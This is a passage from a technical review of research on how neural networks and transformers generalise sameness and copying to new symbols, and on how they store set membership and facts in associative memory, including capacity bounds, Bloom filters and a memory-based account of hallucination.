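Brugiapaglia and colleagues worked out which ways of encoding letters lead to this failure. A feedforward network first multiplies its input vector w by a weight matrix C. If an invertible matrix T transforms every input, a network with weights CT⁻¹ computes the same outputs as the original, because (CT⁻¹)(Tw) = Cw. Training on the transformed data therefore produces an equivalent network, as long as neither the random starting weights nor any penalty on large weights favours C over CT⁻¹. Gaussian starting weights and the common penalty on squared weights meet this requirement when T is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors while preserving their lengths and angles. Swapping Y and Z is such a transformation if the codes of all the letters have the same length and are at right angles to each other.

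The team repeated the experiment with three codes, each 26 numbers long:

| Code for a letter | Are different letters at right angles? | Average ratings of the new words |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot: a single 1, the rest 0 | yes | no separation of YY and ZZ from YZ and ZY |
| Haar: a row of a random orthogonal matrix | yes | no separation |
| Three-bit: three 1s in random places, the rest 0 | in about two-thirds of pairs | YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, but far from perfect |

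The Haar result rules out the simplest explanation of the failure, which is that some input units are never active during training. With one-hot codes, this is true of the units for Y and Z, as in Marcus's example of the four-digit strings. But with Haar codes every input unit is active, and the networks still fail. A new letter's code needs some overlap with the old ones, since training mostly changes the network's response along the directions of the training letters. Three-bit codes provide this overlap because a new letter usually shares active bits with several of the 24 old ones, even though most pairs of letters share none. A quick calculation that treats the codes as independent gives each active bit of a new letter about a 95% chance of having been active in at least one of the 24 training letters.

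Overlap between codes does not guarantee success. Tupper and Shahriari also tried random codes with any number of 1s, and their networks rated YZ and ZY as highly as YY and ZZ. Their activation function and training method differed from those of Brugiapaglia and colleagues, so the codes alone may not explain the difference in results.

How far training reshapes the hidden layer matters too. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, gave each symbol a vector of d random Gaussian numbers and always tested on freshly drawn symbols. They first showed that four hidden units are enough to judge sameness. If s(z) is the sum of the numbers in a vector z, the units can compute

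score = |s(z₁ + z₂)| − k · |s(z₁ − z₂)|

and answer "same" when the score is positive. For two identical vectors the second term is zero, so the answer is right. For two different random vectors the absolute values have the same distribution, and the score is negative with probability (2/π) · arctan(k). That gives 50% for k = 1, 94% for k = 10 and over 99% for k = 100.

Networks whose hidden weights changed a lot in training learned weights of this kind. Tong and Pehlevan derived an approximate formula for the accuracy of these networks. It gives about 97% after five training symbols, whatever the value of d, and simulations agreed with it. Networks whose hidden weights barely changed needed far more symbols, at worst a number that grows with d². The same difference appeared when the inputs were pictures of bit patterns or of shapes made from five squares. On photographs, however, the network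 whose weights changed most did worst, possibly because it overfitted.

These successes probably don't contradict the theorem about orthogonal codes, because random vectors are only roughly orthogonal. A new vector has a small component along the directions that training has changed, and the sign of the score above doesn't depend on that component's size. Distributed codes also help with harder versions of the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a 2023 result in which ordinary networks learned to judge whether two pairs were both matched or both mismatched, provided the symbols had distributed codes. Marcus was therefore right about networks that give every symbol its own units, but his conclusion doesn't extend to every network without built-in variables.

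### Templates and the matrix of repeats

The reply by Boix-Adserà and colleagues concerns transformers and describes a task by templates, strings that mix fixed tokens with placeholders called wildcards. Different wildcards must stand for different tokens, and none may stand for a fixed token already in the template. The template ααβST matches QQRST, but not QQQST, where both wildcards are Q, or QQSST, where β is S. The task of judging sameness has two templates, αα labelled +1 and αβ labelled −1. A template can also be a short program, such as "α=1; β=−1; print(α)". Its label is the number printed, whatever the variables are called. The test strings use tokens that never occurred in training.

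The proof depends on a matrix that shows which positions hold the same token. Let X have one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the column of the token that stands there. Multiplying X by its transpose Xᵀ compares every position with every other. With the vocabulary A, B, C, D, the word AA gives the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), whose dot product is 1. The word AB gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), whose dot product is 0. The four words produce only two different matrices:

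| Word | First row of XXᵀ | Second row of XXᵀ | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | αα |
| CC | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | αα |
| AB | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | αβ |
| CD | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | αβ |

A renaming can't change the matrix. It multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, and XP(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Attention gives a transformer information about whether tokens match even before training. An attention head with random weights gives tokens random scores, but two copies of the same token get correlated scores, whichever token it is. Across many random heads, attention therefore differs between AA and AB in the same way as between CC and CD. If training adjusts only the last layer, the model in effect predicts a label by comparing the new input with all the training inputs and combining their labels. The unseen word CC is nearly as similar to most training words as AA is, so it gets roughly the average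 label of the matching pairs.

In the corresponding calculation for a fully connected network, the similarity of two words depends only on the number of positions in which they have the same token. AA shares no tokens with BB or BC, so it is as similar to the mismatched pair BC as to the matching pair BB. CC and CD share no tokens with any training word, so the network has no basis for giving them different labels.

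For a transformer trained on n examples, Boix-Adserà and colleagues bound the distance between the predicted and the correct label of any string that matches a template:

error ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn), where C and c are constants that depend on the task and the model's settings. The bound's first term comes from random errors in the training labels and shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second depends on ρ, the diversity of the symbols, which equals 1 divided by the largest share of any one template's examples in which the same token occurs as a wildcard.

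Suppose the training words use 24 letters equally often. Each letter appears in 1 of every 24 matching pairs, but in 1 of every 12 mismatched pairs, because these contain two different letters. So ρ is 12, and the second term is 0.29 times C. Adding a million examples with the same 24 letters would not change it. Halving it would take four times the diversity, or 96 letters. If one letter appeared in half of the mismatched pairs, ρ would drop to 2 and the term would rise to 0.71 times C. The value of C is unknown, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many letters are enough, but it does explain why more examples can fail to help when they repeat the same symbols.

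The guarantee covers a very idealised transformer. It has one layer, its width and the dimensions of its embeddings and heads go to infinity, and only the last layer learns while everything below keeps its random starting weights. The proof also uses a cosine activation function for mathematical convenience. Tong and Pehlevan's networks did badly under this kind of training because the hidden features never adapt to the task. The transformer can still succeed because its random features already contain the comparison. Real transformers train all their layers, and the theorem doesn't establish that they will keep using the comparison. In the team's experiments they generalised to new variable names, but needed a very large number of examples for such a simple task.

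### Why producing a new symbol is harder

A network can classify a word as "same" by detecting only that two tokens match, and it has been trained to give that answer. Completing "print(dog)" with "dog" requires the network to carry the token's identity through to the output and raise the probability of a word it has never produced. Networks that count by comparison have a similar problem when they compare a new item correctly but can't pass the result on.

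Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which the input is one token and the answer is the same token. The model might be trained on A, B and C and tested on D. Attention puts all its weight on the single token, so the head multiplies that token's embedding v by a matrix M. The score for each possible answer is the dot product of the result with that answer's embedding. The score for the correct answer is therefore vᵀMv.

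Training on a symbol with embedding v adds roughly a multiple of vvᵀ to M. If v has length one, this raises the symbol's own copying score by one unit. It raises the score of an unseen symbol u by only (v·u)², which averages 1/d for random vectors with d dimensions. Suppose 100 training symbols contribute equally. In 64 dimensions, an unseen symbol gains about 1.6 units and a trained one about 2.5, so some of the copying carries over. In 4,096 dimensions, the unseen symbol gains about 0.02 units and the trained one about 1.02. With more dimensions, the embeddings tend to be closer to right angles, which helps to keep the symbols apart but also means that training does less to help the network copy new ones.

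The theorem covers only the start of training. As the embedding dimension grows, the initial rate at which the loss on the unseen symbol falls approaches zero, even though the training loss still falls. In the team's experiments, copying got worse as the embeddings got larger.

The remedy adds two trainable numbers, a and b, to each attention head. An ordinary head multiplies its query and key matrices into one matrix that determines the attention scores, and its value and output matrices into another that determines what it passes on. Boix-Adserà and colleagues add a multiple of the identity matrix I to each:

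- Adding aI to the query–key matrix raises the score between two positions by a times the dot product of their vectors. A single number thus strengthens the comparison for all tokens, including new ones.
- Adding bI to the value–output matrix makes the head pass on b times the vector it attends to, unchanged. The copying score of every symbol then rises by b times its squared length, so an increase in b that training on A, B and C brings about also helps D.

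Unlike the residual stream, the new term can copy from any position the head attends to. The team proved that with bI added, the loss on an unseen symbol falls at the start of training in the copying task, however large the embeddings are.

On several template tasks, the modified transformers needed about a tenth of the data. The change also slightly improved ordinary language modelling. The team added 288 parameters to GPT-2, which has 117 million, and trained it on two collections of Wikipedia text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on the smaller collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger.

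Ordinary pretraining may have an effect similar to that of the modification. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that a pretrained GPT-2 learned to tell αβα from αββ more easily than one with random starting weights. In several of its heads, the matrices had unusually strong diagonals, as they would if a multiple of I had been added.

### Variables inside a pretrained language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such item-independent steps in the open model Llama3-70B. They used the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant study. Each prompt had two complete examples of one pattern and a third with its last token missing. The tokens were random English ones, and no two examples in a prompt shared a token. Given "fig cap fig", "sun row sun" and "pen oak", the model should answer "pen". Llama3-70B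 was right on 95% of 2,000 prompts.

The team proposed that three groups of attention heads do the work, one after another:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, look from the last token of an example to its earlier copy. From the second "fig" they attend to the first "fig", and they pass on where it stands in the example, not which word it is. The result acts as a variable, A or B.
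- *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, look back from the end of the prompt to the variables of the earlier examples and predict the next one, here A.
- *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, look up the token that has this role in the unfinished example, here "pen".

To test whether the activity represented variables or particular tokens, Yang and colleagues copied it between prompts that used the same tokens in different roles. One prompt followed the ABA pattern, with the example "fig cap fig", and ended in "pen oak". The other followed the ABB pattern, with "cap fig fig", and ended in "oak pen". Its remaining example was changed in the same way. The correct answer to both prompts is "pen". If the activity copied from the second prompt into the first contained only the answer, the output would not change. If it contained the variable B, the model should instead answer with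 the first prompt's second token, "oak", which is correct for neither prompt. Copying the output of the early heads at the end of each example, or of the middle heads at the end of the prompt, shifted the model's output towards "oak".

To test the retrieval heads, the team swapped only the last two tokens of the prompt, keeping the pattern the same, so that "pen oak" became "oak pen". Copying activity between these prompts changed the answer through a group of heads in the later layers, as expected if those heads carry the token itself.

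Attention patterns and ablations supported this account. Each group of heads mostly attended to the positions that its proposed role required. When the team switched off the highest-scoring heads in any one group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers did the same only once nearly all heads were off. The middle group was largely distinct from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of a token and predict what followed it. Scores for these two kinds of head had a correlation of only 0.13.

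The variables weren't perfectly abstract. When Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts in which the same token had different roles, the outputs of the early and middle groups were similar mainly when the role was the same, but they were also somewhat more similar when the token was the same. The team suggests that these traces of the token's identity might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, though they didn't test this. An overall accuracy of 95% also doesn't show whether the errors cluster on particular tokens. In the copying tests by Niu and colleagues, for example, the models copied rare tokens less accurately.

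The copying experiments used only 20 prompts at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they explain its successes better than its failures. Every token also came from Llama3's own vocabulary. The tokens were "arbitrary" in that they were irrelevant to the pattern, but the model still had trained embeddings for them. The results may not extend to tokens without trained embeddings, since some models lose the ability to work with random embeddings during training.

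### When varied symbols produce abstract steps

A pretrained model's training data are too large and mixed for researchers to tell what made these heads appear. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained models the size of GPT-2 from scratch on the same two patterns, with one complete and one unfinished example in each prompt. To measure abstraction, they subtracted the average activity for one pattern at the last token of the complete example and added the average for the other. The "flip rate" is the share of prompts in which the model then gave the answer that the other pattern requires.

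When the model first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With the vocabulary kept at 100, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. These results fit the role of diversity in the bound by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, although that bound covers tasks with fixed labels, not tasks where the answer is a token.

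Li and Webb also tested a condition in which half of the 100 tokens appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. The model did almost perfectly on new prompts that kept to these roles, but it failed when the test reversed them, although the pattern and all the tokens were familiar. It had learned which tokens go with which role, so its answers to a structure-based task depended on the particular items. Models with a much larger vocabulary passed the reversed test even when every token had a fixed role in training.

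More training could also change how the model solved the task. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. A much smaller network, with two layers and half a million parameters, took longer to learn the task with 50 tokens, but its flip rate was 96% as soon as it was accurate. Li and Webb think the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut that the larger model found first.

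The abstract steps in these models only partly matched those in Llama3. Symbol abstraction heads appeared, but the models applied the pattern by gradually rotating the vector at the last position, without separate induction and retrieval heads. More surprisingly, a network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100% with a vocabulary of 10,000. It had two advantages that Tupper and Shahriari's networks lacked when tested on Y and Z. It used one embedding table for all positions, and its test tokens all came from the training vocabulary. Its success therefore doesn't seem to contradict the proofs that fully connected networks fail.

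## Storing which items belong to a set

To tell whether "dax" belongs to the hidden set S, the network has to store that fact in its weights during training and retrieve it later from the embedding of "dax", because comparing the names in a list with each other can't reveal it. How the network stores and retrieves these facts limits how many it can hold and determines how it answers about names it never stored.

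### An embedding as a key

The simplest device for storing such facts is a linear associative memory, a matrix W that turns an item's vector into the vector of an answer. Suppose every item x has an embedding e(x) of length one, which serves as the key, and every answer y has a vector u(y) of length one, which serves as the value. To store the fact that Dax is a baker, add the matrix u(baker)e(dax)ᵀ to W. Its entries are the products of each number in u(baker) with each number in e(dax). Further facts go into the same matrix:

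W = Σ u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ

Here f(x) is the correct answer for item x, and the sum runs over all stored items. To look up "dax", the network multiplies W by e(dax). The result is the sum of all the stored value vectors, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with e(dax). For Dax's own pair, that dot product is 1. If the only other stored fact is that Wug is a pilot, and the two keys have a dot product of 0.1, the result is u(baker) + 0.1u(pilot). The network compares this with the vector of every possible answer and picks the best match, "baker".

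Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, point out that a single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces this matrix, so the matrix can be learned. The copying task of Boix-Adserà and colleagues works in the same way, with each symbol stored as its own answer. Overlap between embeddings helped in that task because it carried some of the copying over to new symbols. When the answers are arbitrary, overlap is harmful because every stored pair adds a little of its own answer to every lookup.

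### How many pairs fit into a matrix

Keys at right angles to each other would remove this interference. But a 1,000-dimensional space has room for only 1,000 vectors at right angles to each other, so a matrix with a million entries would hold only 1,000 pairs. With random keys, which overlap slightly, the matrix can hold many more pairs.

The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. Each of the other stored pairs adds the product of two such numbers, about 1/d with a random sign, to the score of a wrong answer. With n pairs, these contributions add up to about √n/d. For 10,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, a typical wrong answer scores about 0.1 above or below zero, while the right answer scores about 1. However, the right answer has to score higher than all of the nearly 10,000 wrong ones. The highest wrong score is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size,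 which is 0.43 in this example. It reaches 1, the right answer's approximate score, when d² = 2n ln n.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that this rough estimate is the exact threshold for random embeddings as the matrix becomes large. A matrix that retrieves all n pairs almost certainly exists if d² is above 2n ln n by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly does not if d² is below it by any fixed percentage.

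For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, the formula allows about 46,500 pairs, or one for every 21 or 22 entries. A correction for finite sizes, which the paper only conjectures, would raise this to about 67,000. The plain sum of outer products stores fewer pairs because the right answer's score also fluctuates. Barnfield and colleagues prove that it works when d² exceeds 8n ln n, which allows about 13,000 pairs here. To reach the higher capacity, they reserve a small part of the matrix to repair the pairs that the plain sum gets wrong.

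An overfull matrix still retains some information. The same paper calculates how many pairs fit if the right answer only has to rank near the top. If it must rank in the top 1%, the formula gives about 123,000 pairs for the 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, with a vanishing share of failures. The top 1% then contains about 1,230 candidates, so the result helps only if later layers can narrow the choice.

### Storage grows with the number of parameters

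A feed-forward layer can also serve as the memory. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the layer's output for item x is approximately

Σ (e(x)·e(x′))ᵏ u(f(x′))

where the sum runs over all stored items x′. Raising the dot products to the power k leaves the item's own at 1 but shrinks the others. With k = 3, for example, 0.1 becomes 0.001. This layer doesn't need a separate neuron for each item, as the inventories used for counting do, because every neuron helps to store many pairs.

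Nichani and colleagues proved that the number of pairs a memory can store can grow in proportion to its number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. The matrix has d² parameters, and a feed-forward layer with m hidden neurons has 2md. To test this, they trained both kinds of memory to return each item itself and measured the largest number of items at which accuracy was at least 99%. This number grew as predicted.

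They also trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts. Each input contained a subject and a relation, like "France" and "capital", hidden among random noise tokens, and the model had to return the matching answer. Again, the number of facts it could store grew linearly with its total number of parameters, over a wide range of model shapes. For a fixed collection of 1,024 facts, attention parameters could replace feed-forward parameters with accuracy staying near 100%, as long as the attention layer had enough parameters to pick out the subject and the relation from the noise.

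Membership in S is a special case because there are only two answers. The proof for the matrix assumes that every item has a different answer, and Nichani and colleagues warn that capacity may otherwise fall to about d. For membership, only the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores matters. That difference is the dot product of the item's embedding with a single vector of d numbers, so most of the matrix's million entries are of no use. A feed-forward layer can do better because it first expands the embedding into m hidden values, and m can be much larger than d.

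### Bits per parameter

Counting pairs doesn't compare tasks fairly, since one of 10,000 possible jobs takes more information to store than a "yes" or "no". Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measured capacity in bits. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits, and no pattern links one sequence to another.

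A trained model assigns higher probabilities to sequences it has memorised, so they can be encoded in fewer bits. The total saving across the dataset is the amount the model has memorised. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at a ceiling that depended on the model's size. The ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, enough for some 35,700 sequences.

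These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best possible weights. They also come from models with at most 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues compare them with Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, and cite early research on single-layer networks that found a maximum of 2 bits per parameter. At that maximum, a single vector of 1,000 numbers can store membership labels assigned by coin flip for about 2,000 names.

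### What it costs to store a set

If a coin flip decides the label of each of N names, there are 2^N equally likely labellings, and a memory that can reproduce any of them needs N bits. Nichani and colleagues prove more generally that perfect recall of N items takes N log₂M bits when each item has one of M equally likely answers. Storing the labels of the 80 trained names therefore takes 80 bits, the capacity of about 23 parameters at 3.51 bits each.

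Most sets are much smaller than the collection they come from, so they can be stored in less than one bit per possible item. Suppose a set contains 10,000 of 10 million possible names. Storing one bit per name would take 10 million bits, but there are only about 2^114,000 possible sets of this size, so about 114,000 bits are enough to store the set exactly, or 11.4 bits per member.

The memory needs even fewer bits if it may wrongly accept a share ε of the non-members. Suppose the collection is so large that the members are a negligible part of it. In any given state, the memory then accepts a share of about ε of all names, and these must include every member. A random set of n members meets this condition with probability about εⁿ. Covering all possible sets therefore takes at least (1/ε)ⁿ states, and distinguishing that many states takes n log₂(1/ε) bits. This is log₂(1/ε) bits per member,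 or 6.6 bits for ε = 1%, and each halving of ε adds one bit.

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom proposed in 1970, comes fairly close to this minimum. It consists of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions, which turn any name into k seemingly random positions among those bits. To add a name, the filter sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To check a name, it looks at the same positions and answers "yes" only if all of them are 1. It never rejects a member, but other names may by chance have set all the bits of a non-member. With n members, the probability of this is approximately

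ε ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

A Bloom filter with m bits and n members has the lowest false-positive rate when it uses k = (m/n) ln 2 hash functions, which leaves about half the bits at 1. A non-member then passes all k checks with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a false-positive rate of ε requires k = log₂(1/ε). Solving for m gives n log₂(1/ε)/ln 2, or about 1.44 log₂(1/ε) bits per member. For 10,000 members and ε = 1%, the filter needs about 95,900 bits (12 kilobytes) and seven hash functions.

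| Storing 10,000 members among 10 million names | Bits per member | Total bits | Parameters, at 3.51 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 11.4 | 114,000 | 32,500 |
| 1% of non-members accepted, Bloom filter | 9.6 | 95,900 | 27,300 |
| 1% of non-members accepted, minimum for very large collections | 6.6 | 66,400 | 18,900 |

With 10 billion possible names instead of 10 million, exact storage would rise to about 21 bits per member, while the other two rows would stay the same. The parameter counts are rough because they are based on a capacity measured on a different task, storing random token sequences.

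Recognising something also takes far fewer bits than reproducing it. One of the random sequences in the capacity experiments takes 704 bits to store in full, but only 6.6 bits to recognise with a 1% error rate. With ordinary text, Morris and colleagues could sometimes tell from a model's loss on a passage whether the passage had been in the training data, with an F1 score of 0.97, even though they could not get the model to reproduce any training passages. (F1 combines precision and recall, and guessing scores 0.5 in this test.) Recognition also fails when there is too much to store. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, nine times as much training data lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.55.

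### False membership as the cheapest error

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, apply this reasoning to the false statements of language models. True statements are the members of a set, and the far more numerous statements that are plausible but false are the non-members. The model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. As the true statements become a vanishing share of the total, the minimum memory per member approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the confidences for members and those for non-members:

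KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log₂(P(c)/Q(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that a member gets confidence c, and Q(c) is the same probability for a non-member. A Bloom filter gives every member a confidence of 1 and gives a non-member the same confidence with probability ε. The sum then has a single term, log₂(1/ε), which is the minimum derived above.

The formula also covers memories that wrongly reject some members. If a memory may reject 10% of the members and accept 1% of the non-members, the minimum falls from 6.6 to 5.5 bits per member. A memory that uses 5.5 bits per member and rejects no members would have to accept about 2.2% of the non-members. A stricter cutoff on the model's confidence can therefore reduce false acceptances, but only by rejecting more true statements.

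Guo and Li then ask which errors a model should make if its memory is limited and its training minimises the usual logarithmic loss. The best solution gives all members the same high confidence and most non-members a confidence of zero, but some non-members get the same confidence as the members. This uses the memory better than forgetting some of the facts or being slightly unsure about all of them. They report the same tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained language models fine-tuned on made-up ID numbers and real ISBNs.

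Guo and Li let the model reject every statement that was not in the training data. It still makes errors because it can't always distinguish those statements from the ones that were. Kalai and colleagues describe a different kind of error, which comes from facts that were rare or missing in training.

Whether this explains much of what large models get wrong depends on how scarce their memory is. At 3.51 bits per parameter, 10,000 facts would take up a tiny fraction of a model with billions of parameters. Guo and Li reply that training discourages pure memorisation, and that language and reasoning take up the available memory first because they reduce the loss more. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many bits a real model devotes to a given set of facts. The theorem also averages errors separately over members and non-members, which can make false acceptances look rarer than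 they are. In the example with 10 million names, 1% of the non-members is about 99,900 names, ten times the number of members, so if someone asked about names picked at random, only one "yes" in eleven would be correct.

### Attention heads that resemble Bloom filters

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, reports that some attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models behave like Bloom filters, responding when the current token has already occurred in the text. In GPT-2 Small, four heads gave a repeated word's first occurrence 51 to 146 times as much attention as they gave an earlier position when there was no repeat. These heads rarely missed a repetition, and some also responded to synonyms.

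A Bloom filter should make more false positives as it fills up, and the head L3H0 at first appeared to do so. But that experiment had increased the length of the text along with the number of different tokens. When Balogh kept the length at 200 tokens, L3H0 responded to every new token, even with only five different tokens in the text. Ordinary heads that he used as controls did the same, so he dropped L3H0 from the list. The three remaining heads behaved as follows:

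| Different tokens in the text | L1H11, false positives | L0H1, false positives | L0H5, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 180 | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% |

Only L1H11 follows the Bloom formula, and the evidence for it is weak. Balogh reports a perfect fit with m ≈ 5 bits and k = 0.86, but the curve has two adjustable parameters, and three of its five points are at 100%, which almost any saturating curve would fit. Since k is the number of hash functions, a value below one is also hard to interpret. Each head has 64 dimensions, but with 180 items L0H1 and L0H5 are far more accurate than a 64-bit Bloom filter could be. This is probably because attention keeps a separate key for every earlier token and can compare the current token with each of them, so it doesn't have to compress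 the text into a fixed number of bits.

The heads also do more than detect repetition. When Balogh replaced the outputs of all four original candidate heads with their averages, perplexity rose by 9.3% on sentences with repeated words and by 13.0% on sentences without them.

Even a perfect head of this kind would not store the set S, because it only tests whether a name occurred earlier in the input. Balogh suggests monitoring these heads for signs of hallucination, but a false positive means that the head has misclassified a new token as a repeated one, which doesn't show whether the model's output is factually correct.

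### What a memorising network does with an unseen item

An associative memory has no built-in way to indicate that an item is missing. Given the embedding of an unseen name, it returns a mixture of stored answers, each weighted by how similar its key is to the new embedding. One of the possible answers will still match this mixture best. If one stored item is clearly more similar to the new name than the others are, a feed-forward layer that raises the dot products to a high power returns approximately that item's answer.

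The strength of the match can reveal that a name is new, but only when the memory holds few names relative to its number of dimensions. Suppose a linear memory stores random labels of +1 and −1 by multiplying each name's embedding by its label and adding up the results. A known name then scores about +1 or −1, matching its label, and an unseen name scores about 0. Both scores have a random spread of √(n/d) for n names in d dimensions. With 80 names in 1,000 dimensions, the spread is 0.28, so rejecting every score between −0.5 and 0.5 would reject about 92% of the unseen names and keep about 96% of the known ones. With 1,000 names, the spread is 1, and the same cutoff would wrongly accept 62% of the unseen names.

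A model can give a plausible answer using only the other parts of the question. Nichani and colleagues found that a simplified transformer learning facts passes through an intermediate stage in which it uses only the relation. Asked for the capital of France at this stage, it would name the capital of a random country. With further training, it learns to use the subject as well. It would presumably keep giving random capitals for a country that never occurs in training, at least if that country's embedding is at right angles to the others, because training then never adjusts the weights that respond to that embedding.

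Networks trained on the same random labels can give different answers for an unseen item, so the answer doesn't depend only on a resemblance that all networks detect in the same way. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave a random label to every training photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained 20 convolutional networks on these same labels, each from different random starting weights. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs. On unseen photographs, they became more confident as training went on but disagreed more and more. Across starting weights, the answers for unseen photographs were evenly spread over the ten classes. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed much less.

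A network's answer for an unseen photograph therefore depended on its random starting weights. Each network may still have relied on resemblance, but measured it using its own features. The networks disagreed even more on unseen inputs when Attri and Guth replaced the photographs with random pixels. These results suggest that each trained network would answer confidently about S for the 20 unseen names, and that a second training run would change many of the answers, though this extrapolates from images to names.

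The same experiments show that a network doesn't store each label independently of the others. The larger the dataset, the fewer times the network had to see each photograph before it got 95% of the labels right. This number was roughly a + b/n for n photographs. With random labels, a was about 35 and b about 75,000, which gives 59 presentations of each photograph in a dataset of 3,125 but only 36 in a dataset of 50,000. The total number of presentations was therefore about 35n + 75,000, where the 75,000 doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. One possible reading is that the network first needs some general preparation, which is the same however many labels it then stores, but Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open.

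### One network for a rule and its exceptions

Many real sets follow a rule with exceptions, as when most names ending in "-ix" belong to S but a few don't. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out when a single network can both learn the rule and memorize the exceptions. Each input in their model is a vector of d random numbers. Most training labels follow a rule based on which side of a hidden plane the vector lies on, and the rest are random "facts". The network isn't told which labels are random. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels of the training inputs.

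A linear classifier can't both follow the rule and memorise the random labels well. To follow the rule, its only adjustable vector would have to point along the hidden direction, which contains no information about the random labels. Changing the regularisation, which penalises large weights, improves one ability but worsens the other.

Kernel methods, which behave like very wide networks with fixed random hidden weights, can escape this conflict. They compare a new input with every training input and combine the training labels according to the similarity ρ. In the theory, a kernel of the following form can represent all the kernels considered:

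K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

Two different random inputs in 10,000 dimensions have a similarity ρ of about 0.01, so the linear term is proportional to 0.01 and the squared term to only 0.0001. For an input compared with itself, both ρ and ρ² are 1. The squared term therefore lets the network correct its answer for one training input while hardly affecting any other. The linear term is still large enough across thousands of examples for the network to learn the rule. The feed-forward memory of Nichani and colleagues uses powers of similarity for the same purpose.

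Any kernel with a squared term can recall all the facts if the regularisation is close to zero, but the balance between the terms affects how well it learns the rule. For training with squared error, Farné and colleagues found a ratio μ₁/μ⋆ at which the network can recall every fact and still learn the rule as accurately as any of these kernels allows. This ratio is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are facts and 0.44 when half are. At higher ratios, the network can learn the rule equally well, but only with regularisation that makes it forget some facts. If the ratio is lower, it still recalls the facts but learns the rule less well. With the hinge loss, another common training objective, no kernel is optimal for both recalling facts and learning the rule.

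These methods still make more errors on new inputs than the theoretical minimum. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the best kernel trained with squared error is wrong about the rule on 20.8% of new inputs, close to the minimum of 20.1%. But quadrupling a large training set only halves the kernel's error, while the theoretical minimum falls to a quarter.

Networks that learn their own features may do better. Farné and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats, dogs and cars. The cats and dogs had their correct labels, and the 1,228 cars had random ones. The team then froze the learned features and refitted only the output layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random features, the output layer that was best at telling new cats from new dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With the features of a trained four-layer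 network, the best output layer still reproduced all of them. This task may be easier than the one in the mathematical model, where nothing about an input shows whether its label follows the rule, because here only the exceptions are cars.

Exceptions among names could be of either kind. If they look like any other name in "-ix", a network can store the exceptions in its training data and apply the rule for "-ix" to new names. But it will get every new exception wrong, because the squared term that stores exceptions contributes almost nothing for inputs that were not in the training data.

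## Corpus frequency as a substitute for the answer

A network may have stored how often an item appears in text and little else about it, but for some questions that is nearly enough. Texts tend to mention large countries more often than small ones, so a model that always names the more frequently mentioned of two countries will usually be right about which is larger, even if it has no information about their areas.

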